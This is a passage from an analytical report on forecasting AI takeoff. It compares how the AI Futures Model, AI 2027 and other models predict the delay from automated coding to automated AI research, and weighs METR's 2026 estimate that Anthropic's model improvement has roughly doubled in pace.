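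## Which assumptions change the predicted delay most?

The date of automated coding and the delay from then until automated research depend mostly on different assumptions, although forecasters often quote the two together. A forecaster can change assumptions in a way that moves the date by a decade but barely changes the delay, or the reverse.

### The date depends mostly on time horizons

In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, the date of the automated coder (AC) depends most on how the forecaster extrapolates the time horizon, the length of coding task an AI can complete. Kwa reports in METR's note that the AC can move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one parameter, which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. At 1.0, every doubling takes the same amount of progress, and at 0.9, each takes 10% less than the last. If the first doubling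 takes a month's worth of progress, 20 doublings, enough to make the tasks a million times longer, take 20 months' worth at 1.0 but fewer than nine at 0.9.

With Kokotajlo's settings, switching to a constant doubling time for time horizons moves the predicted date of the automated coder (AC) five years later, to 2034. Also assuming that horizons keep doubling about every four months, as they have recently, brings the date back to 2030. In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median AC date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the team had switched to a newer version of METR's time horizon measurements.

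Time horizons have no direct effect on the model's results after the AC arrives. Raising the parameter from 0.9 to 1.0 still lengthens the time from AC to superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than four. The developers attribute this mainly to the later start, because compute grows more slowly by then. They tested this by delaying the AC to about 2040, once with this parameter and once with a slower current doubling time. In both cases, superintelligence arrived four years and two months after the AC.

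The predicted date of fully automated coding also depends on how much AI speeds up research before then. The new model's median settings put the superhuman coder (SC) in December 2031, five years later than the most comparable version of AI 2027's timelines model. AI Futures Project attributes about one of those years to new parameter values, mostly for time horizons. It attributes about two to AI contributing less to research before the SC, one to slower growth in compute and staff, and one to counting experiment compute as an input. Most of the revision therefore came from assumptions about research, which also affect the delay.

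### AI 2027's four months with other inputs

The table shows how AI 2027's predicted time from the SC to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) changes with different inputs. The calculations use the earlier interpolation formula and leave out the 15% chance that there is no gap.

| Human-only years | Multiplier | Gap | What it would mean in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Rises from 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | AI 2027's central estimate |
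| 4 | Rises from 5 to 12 | 6.4 months | Near-identical copies share blind spots, which halves the value of a SAR |
| 4 | Rises from 2 to 25 | 0.7 years | Instant coding only doubles the pace of research, but AI that chooses experiments well is as useful as AI 2027 expects |
| 4 | Rises from 2 to 8 | 1.1 years | Scarce compute also holds back a laboratory full of SARs |
| 4 | Stays at 2 | 2 years | AI writes the code but gives no further help until it becomes a SAR |
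| 30 | Rises from 5 to 25 | 3 years | Research judgement needs discoveries that would take people decades |

If the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) follows around the end of July with the original inputs. If the multiplier starts at 2 and rises as research progresses, the SAR arrives around the end of November. If it stays at 2 throughout, the SAR arrives in March 2029. With the original multipliers but 30 human-only years of work between the SC and the SAR, the SAR arrives in March 2030.

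The predicted delay depends more on the starting multiplier than on the final one. Lowering the starting multiplier from 5 to 2 adds about four months. Raising the final multiplier from 25 to 417, a figure Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high, shortens the delay by less than three months. The starting multiplier matters more because the laboratory spends most of the gap with an AI only somewhat better than the original coder. When the multiplier rises from 2 to 25, the first half of the work takes 6.8 months and the second half takes 1.9.

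Within Kokotajlo and Lifland's own ranges, the human-only years matter most. Their range of 1.5 to 10 years gives a gap of under two months to a year. Their range for the coder's multiplier, 3.4 to 10, gives three to six months. Their poll-based range for the SAR's multiplier, 8 to 139, gives about three to eight months. A coder's multiplier of 2 is outside their range, but someone who thinks compute is a severe bottleneck could easily defend it.

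The multiplier's smooth rise to 25 shortens the gap considerably. If the SC made research only 10% faster, the formula would still give a gap of 1.1 years, or 1.7 years if only the part of the multiplier above 1 grows exponentially. People alone would need four years. Arguing that automated coding won't speed up research much is therefore not enough to get a gap of several years from this model. A sceptic would also have to argue that the AI would remain a poor researcher until shortly before it became a SAR, or that people would need far more than four years.

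### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model's developers also published a sensitivity analysis, which covers the time from the AC to superintelligence. The rate at which research taste improves with effective compute has the largest effect. Several other assumptions can each stretch the period to more than 6.5 years, compared with about five in the median simulation:

- how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024
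- how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute
- how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour
- how good the AC's taste is when it arrives
- how much better the top human researcher's taste is than the median researcher's
- how far an AI must improve beyond a SAR before it matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks

The last of these can't affect the gap between the AC and the SAR, because it concerns only what happens after the SAR. The others can, but not necessarily in the same proportions. The calculations below use a simplified version of the model's equations to separate the two periods. They hold compute and coding fixed, ignore the limits on taste, and treat the laboratory's taste as equal to the AI's. Except in the last row, the AI starts with the median researcher's taste.

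| Assumption | Length of each doubling of taste relative to the last | Time to SAR (median case = 1) | Time to superintelligent AI researcher (median case = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste exponent halved, to 0.124 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 78 |
| Median case, 0.248 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponent at the threshold, 0.315 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Exponent doubled, to 0.496 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Median exponent, but the AI's taste starts at 2 | 1.2 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

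The median taste exponent of 0.248 is close to 0.315, the threshold above which progress from taste alone accelerates. Raising the exponent by just over 27% would make each doubling take less time than the last, while halving it would make each take about 2.9 times as long as the last. The evidence for the exponent can't distinguish between these cases, because Redwood Research's comparisons ranged from one to six standard deviations of human ability per tenfold increase in effective compute, and the threshold corresponds to about 1.7.

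Crossing the threshold has no sudden effect on the gap. With an exponent of 0.315, the AI becomes a SAR in about two-thirds of the median time, and a slightly lower exponent would give almost the same result. The threshold has a much larger effect on progress beyond the SAR.

Changing the exponent affects the gap more than switching between slowing and accelerating doublings did in the earlier comparison, because a higher exponent also shortens the first doubling, which that comparison held fixed. New chips would narrow the range of predicted gaps, because taste rises with training compute as well as with better software. If effective compute grew at a constant rate, halving the exponent would only double the gap.

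The AC's starting taste matters at least as much for the gap as the exponent does. An AC that starts with a taste of 2 becomes a SAR in about a fifth of the median time, whereas doubling the exponent cuts the time to a third. The exponent matters more for the longer progression to a superintelligent AI researcher. The published ranking is therefore a good guide to the whole takeoff, but it probably understates how much the gap depends on the AC's starting taste.

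If the best human researchers' taste is further ahead of the median, an AI has to improve more to match them, but each step is also worth more because the model measures AI's progress in standard deviations. If the top researcher were 5.3 times as good as the median, instead of 3.7 times, an AI that moved through the human range at the same rate would reach the threshold for accelerating progress, and the gap would be about a sixth shorter. At 3.25 times, the median answer from the eight researchers surveyed for AI 2027, each doubling would take a third longer than the last. The survey was too small to rule out either value.

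Forecasters disagree most widely about how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, with the developers' estimates ranging from 2 to 201 times. At the start of the gap, this disagreement changes the pace of research by only about a factor of two. With the August update's coding uplift of 32 and today's compute, the same formula makes research between 1.2 and 2.5 times faster when the AC arrives. The disagreement would matter more if coding labour kept growing during a long gap.

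### Why early dates come with short gaps

In the AI Futures Model, simulations with an early SC also tend to have a fast takeoff. Part of this link comes from AI Futures Project's assumption that fast gains in coding go with fast gains in taste, so the simulations provide no independent evidence for that part.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, the AC arrives in 2028 and the gap lasts six months. In the other, it arrives in 2034 and the gap lasts three years. The average gap is 21 months, but anyone who saw an AC arrive in 2028 should expect a six-month gap. If the gap were unrelated to the arrival date, their best estimate would still be 21 months.

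Correlation therefore makes the average delay a poor guide to how much warning automated coding would give. The warning is shortest when automated coding comes early, which is also when a laboratory or government has had the least time to prepare. Correlation also spreads out the predicted dates for the SAR. In the example, the SAR arrives in either mid-2028 or 2037. Without the correlation, it would arrive between those dates half the time.

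Kokotajlo doubts the link, because a late AC would have far more compute and might use it very inefficiently at first. The growth law supports part of his argument. Suppose an AC needs a million times today's effective compute. One laboratory gets there with 100 times the training compute and 10,000 times the software efficiency, and another with 10,000 times the training compute and 100 times the software efficiency. The second laboratory has used up fewer of the easy ideas, so with the same research effort its software improves about four times as fast in percentage terms. It also has 100 times as many chips for experiments as the first, if research compute has grown in proportion to training compute.

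The model already includes these advantages, yet in the developers' tests a later automated coder (AC) still leads to a slower takeoff, seemingly because slower compute growth outweighs them. Kokotajlo would be right only if early ACs were so wasteful that AI could improve them unusually easily. If the AC came late because research contained unforeseen obstacles, those obstacles could also lengthen the gap. The reason for a late AC matters more than its date, and the model cannot represent most of the possible reasons.

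### The models compared

The models' sensitivity to their assumptions has not been studied in equal depth. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which lets readers change the inputs to Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, describes its own analysis of which parameters matter as superficial. For the Full Takeoff Model and *GATE*, the table therefore gives the assumption that directly determines the size of the gap.

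| Model | How it represents the gap | Most influential assumption about the delay | Data or judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Years of human work, divided by a rising multiplier | How many years people alone would need | Judgement |
| AI Futures Model | Improvement in taste from the AC's level to the top researcher's | How quickly taste improves with effective compute, along with the AC's starting taste | Indirect data from other skills, adjusted by judgement; the direct tests from 2026 cover only tasks with quick feedback |
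| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | Extra effective compute to go from 20% to 100% of tasks | The size of that increase, anywhere from 10 to 100 million times | Judgement, informed by loose comparisons with language models and brains |
| *GATE* | A fraction of the distance from early-2025 training runs to full automation | The size of that fraction | Judgement, based on two rough guesses |
| Kwa's model | No separate gap, only a rising automated share of AI research | How quickly effective compute turns into automation, and how quickly ideas get harder to find | Educated guesses, partly taken from other models |

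## Is automated coding speeding up AI research as the models expect?

Models that separate coding from research taste predict that, at present, having AI write most of a laboratory's code should raise coding output enormously but speed up research only a little. Research should speed up more once AI also gets better at choosing experiments. The AI Futures Model's throughput formula shows how large the difference should be. The table assumes today's compute, unchanged research taste and Lifland's figure of 15 for the speedup from unlimited coding labour.

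| Coding labour | Pace of research |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 1.3 times |
| 8 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 times | 1.5 times |
| 32 times (median when the automated coder arrives) | 1.7 times |

By this formula, a laboratory with eight times the coding labour does research only 40% faster. In November 2026, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, and the central estimate implies a larger speedup than any in the table.

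### How much coding AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't translate directly into a speedup. Coding would be up to five times faster if the AI's 80% used to take people 80% of their coding time, but at most 1.4 times faster if it was the easy part and took only 30%. Anthropic also reports an eightfold rise in merged code, but that doesn't translate directly into a speedup either, because nobody knows how valuable the extra code is.

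Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI helps them. AI Futures Project cites a median answer of 1.25 times for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and an average of 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic began using internally in February 2026. The comparison is rough because the earlier survey selected heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the two figures are different kinds of average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff with access to the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before.

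METR considers the October answers very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort. METR also pointed out, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports, that a gain for one person does not mean an equal gain for the company. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had already criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the framing. METR's own study of AI's effect on coders found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

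### Who leads the research

Anthropic measures the automation of research separately. In a September post on the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This figure is also self-reported, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over to Claude than the first 26% was. In Kwa's model, however, the last few percentage points of automation need by far the largest increases in effective compute.

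OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that, by the company's own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Agents that need this much help could still save researchers a lot of time, but they aren't close to running a research programme.

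Kirgis and colleagues, working independently of the AI laboratories, tested agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the unpublished research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. The forecasting models predict this result for an AI that learns to code before it learns research taste. But two projects are too few to establish how often agents fail, Anthropic has since released stronger models, and authors may judge a project harshly for departing from their own approach.

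### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A better test of whether research has sped up is how fast the resulting models improve. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic reported a considerable speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report with a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

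METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

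In September, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. According to thezvi, the company still estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its researchers had worked at Anthropic from mid-August to late October, where they conducted about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on compute, staff numbers and algorithmic efficiency. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

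The main public evidence is an index, adapted by Anthropic from Epoch AI's, that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

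The estimate also relies on models that outsiders can't test, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, which didn't include the newest models. thezvi acknowledges that, with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that growth has otherwise continued at its old rate. A single jump is hard to tell apart from a lasting change of pace over one year, but the two lead to very different forecasts.

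METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that Anthropic didn't simply start increasing its training compute faster, and it found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace. The 80% is a judgement about what remains after METR ruled out some alternatives, and readers can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

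Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a sceptic found the assessment "missing too much", and that critics had already questioned whether METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's own team also had some disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

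Comparable evidence from other laboratories is scarce. *2027*, a hobby blog by therandomarchivist, reports that Google's chief executive told investors in October that AI was already helping the company train and release models faster. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has published how its base models' ability to predict text has changed over time and has suggested that others use this as a measure of progress.

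### More than coding alone should give

METR's figure covers all improvement in Anthropic's models, including gains from more compute, whereas the forecasting models' progress multiplier covers only software. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that half of ordinary progress comes from growth in training compute. If they are right and that half continues at its old pace, then for AI to make overall progress a times as fast, software progress must be 2a − 1 times as fast. The table applies this formula to METR's estimates, attributing 80% of each acceleration to AI.

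| METR's estimate of the acceleration | Overall speedup due to AI | Software speedup due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models included) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's index) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 3 (high end) | 2.6 | 4.2 |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives an overall speedup from AI of a factor of 1.7. This is less than a doubling, so METR's central estimate conflicts less with the Opus 5.5 system card than the headlines suggest.

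If the low estimates are right, coding could explain the whole speedup, since the AI Futures Model's formula gives 1.4 for eight times the coding labour and 1.5 for 12 times. The central figure of 2.4 is harder to explain, because the formula gives only 1.7 even for an automated coder (AC). Anthropic doesn't seem to have an AC, as METR heard that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom works on its own. If the staff are 12 times as productive at research as a whole, Kwa's range for the contribution of labour gives a speedup between 12^0.1 ≈ 1.3 and 12^0.35 ≈ 2.4. Kwa's model therefore reaches the central estimate only if the Slack polls are right and the contribution of labour is at the top of that range.

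AI may already be helping with more than code, such as by saving chip time or suggesting better experiments. Some of the improvement that the AI Futures Model predicts between the AC and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would then be happening before the AC, so the gap between them would be shorter. Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that Opus 5.5 designs experiments efficiently makes this plausible. Their tests roughly suggest that Opus 5.5 has a taste of 3.3 on tasks with quick feedback. If it had the same taste across all of research, the AI Futures Model would predict about three times the research effort from taste alone. METR's estimate is consistent with that only near its high end, so good taste on tasks with quick feedback probably doesn't extend to everything a laboratory has to decide.

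A less dramatic explanation is that automated coding lets Anthropic build many more training environments. These would raise scores on well-specified tasks, which the index measures, but would do little to improve the choice of research directions. METR acknowledges that the index might exaggerate real improvement for reasons like this, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If this explanation is right, a laboratory could double its pace on the index without narrowing the gap between automated coding and automated AI research.

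METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. This finding bears directly on the dispute over whether labour can replace compute, and it comes from inside a laboratory, which has the relevant data. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and METR isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so the finding can't yet replace the figures on experiment compute that Cunningham and colleagues asked laboratories to publish.

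### Naam's objection

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the forecasters rely on the wrong data. He uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. Real work there is messier than benchmark tasks, and AI can handle only much shorter pieces of it than METR's time horizons suggest. The length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted. Naam explains that benchmark designers need tasks a computer can score, so their tasks are tidier than the ones people do at work.

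METR concedes much of this in a caveat about its index. But Naam's data have their own selection problem. People give AI harder tasks as it gets better, so the success rate on the tasks they choose may rise slowly even while the AI improves quickly. The trend also covers only four months. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't released any of the same quality, so he can't rule out that progress there has doubled.

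Naam and METR could both be right. An AI that can't finish a week-long project alone can still save a researcher hours every day. Naam's objection is a bigger problem for forecasts that extrapolate time horizons until AI can replace the coding staff, as the original AI Futures Model did. The AI Futures Project had already started moving away from that method in August, for its own reasons.

### How the forecasters changed their minds

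In April, the AI Futures Project brought Kokotajlo's median date for the AC forward to mid-2028. In August, it added two other ways to estimate the date, because nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does.

The team prefers to extrapolate coding uplift. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, A the uplift at which an AC arrives and D the doubling time, then

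time to AC = D × log₂[(A − 1)/(U − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder (AC), and five months for the uplift above 1 to double. These give 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or about May 2028. It would take 13 months starting from the uplift of 4 in Anthropic's spring survey, and 33 months starting from 1.2, the top of METR's measured range. Requiring an uplift of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months. The date therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps coders now, which the surveys measure badly. Kokotajlo's doubling time also comes partly from those surveys, though he lengthened it because two researchers he respects thought progress was slower.

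The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the forecasters guess how much a company would earn by the time it developed an automated coder (AC). Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on prices and on how much compute a company devotes to customers, as well as on AI capabilities.

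All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking because he had guessed the inputs separately. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose all the inputs and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. The team also estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

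The August update also changed how the model treats the period after the AC. Besides the new training step, which slows takeoff, Brendan Halstead added an allowance for unknown delays when one step of research has to wait for another. In a quarter of his simulations, at least six months must pass between the AC and an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He also worried that AI agents' poor judgement and unreliable behaviour could become the main obstacle to automated coding, even if their narrow technical skill kept improving.

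Three months later the forecasts moved much further. In the November update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speedup from AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a SAR in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. The group gives a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

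METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change. Thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo had given an acceleration this large only about a 4% chance. But if METR's low estimate of 1.3 is right, AI's contribution is about 1.2 instead of 1.7, and the lead over AI 2027 would probably disappear. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt these would undermine the main conclusion. Thezvi shares their alarm but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

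Lifland's date for a SAR has moved about three years earlier since August, but the gap between an AC and a SAR hasn't necessarily changed much. His December 2025 forecast already implied a median gap of no more than 15 months, so the gap had much less room to shrink. An AC can't arrive after a SAR, so if no laboratory had an AC on 10 November 2026, a SAR by the end of 2027 leaves less than 14 months between them. In Thezvi's account of the forecasters' discussion, research taste is still the main limiting factor, because people remain necessary as long as they have better ideas than the AI.

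### One speedup with several explanations

The available measurements can't show why research has sped up less than coding. Suppose Anthropic has eight times the coding output and its true software speedup is 1.4, near the bottom of METR's range. Several quite different situations produce that result in the AI Futures Model's formula.

| What holds research back | Useful coding labour | Speedup from unlimited coding labour | Average value of each experiment | Pace of research today | Pace when coding labour reaches 32 times |
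|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce compute | 8 times | 15 times | Unchanged | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Low-value code | 3.4 times | 201 times | Unchanged | 1.4 | 2.5, if the code is all useful by then |
| Weak research taste | 8 times | 201 times | 20% lower | 1.4 | 2.0, if taste does not improve |

In the first row, all the code is useful, but a shortage of chips delays experiments. In the second, there is enough compute, but more than half of the extra code achieves nothing. In the third, the code is good and there are enough chips, but the laboratory runs more experiments that aren't worth running, perhaps because AI agents choose some of them. Counts of merged code and an index of finished models look the same in all three cases.

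The three cases imply different gaps between automated coding and automated research. If compute is scarce, an automated coder would add little, and the laboratory would have to wait for better taste or more chips. If much of the code is worthless, research would speed up considerably as coding agents improved, even before they could choose experiments. If taste is the problem, better agents would help less than they should until their judgement improved. Kirgis and colleagues' two rejected projects are the only direct evidence here that this happens in practice.
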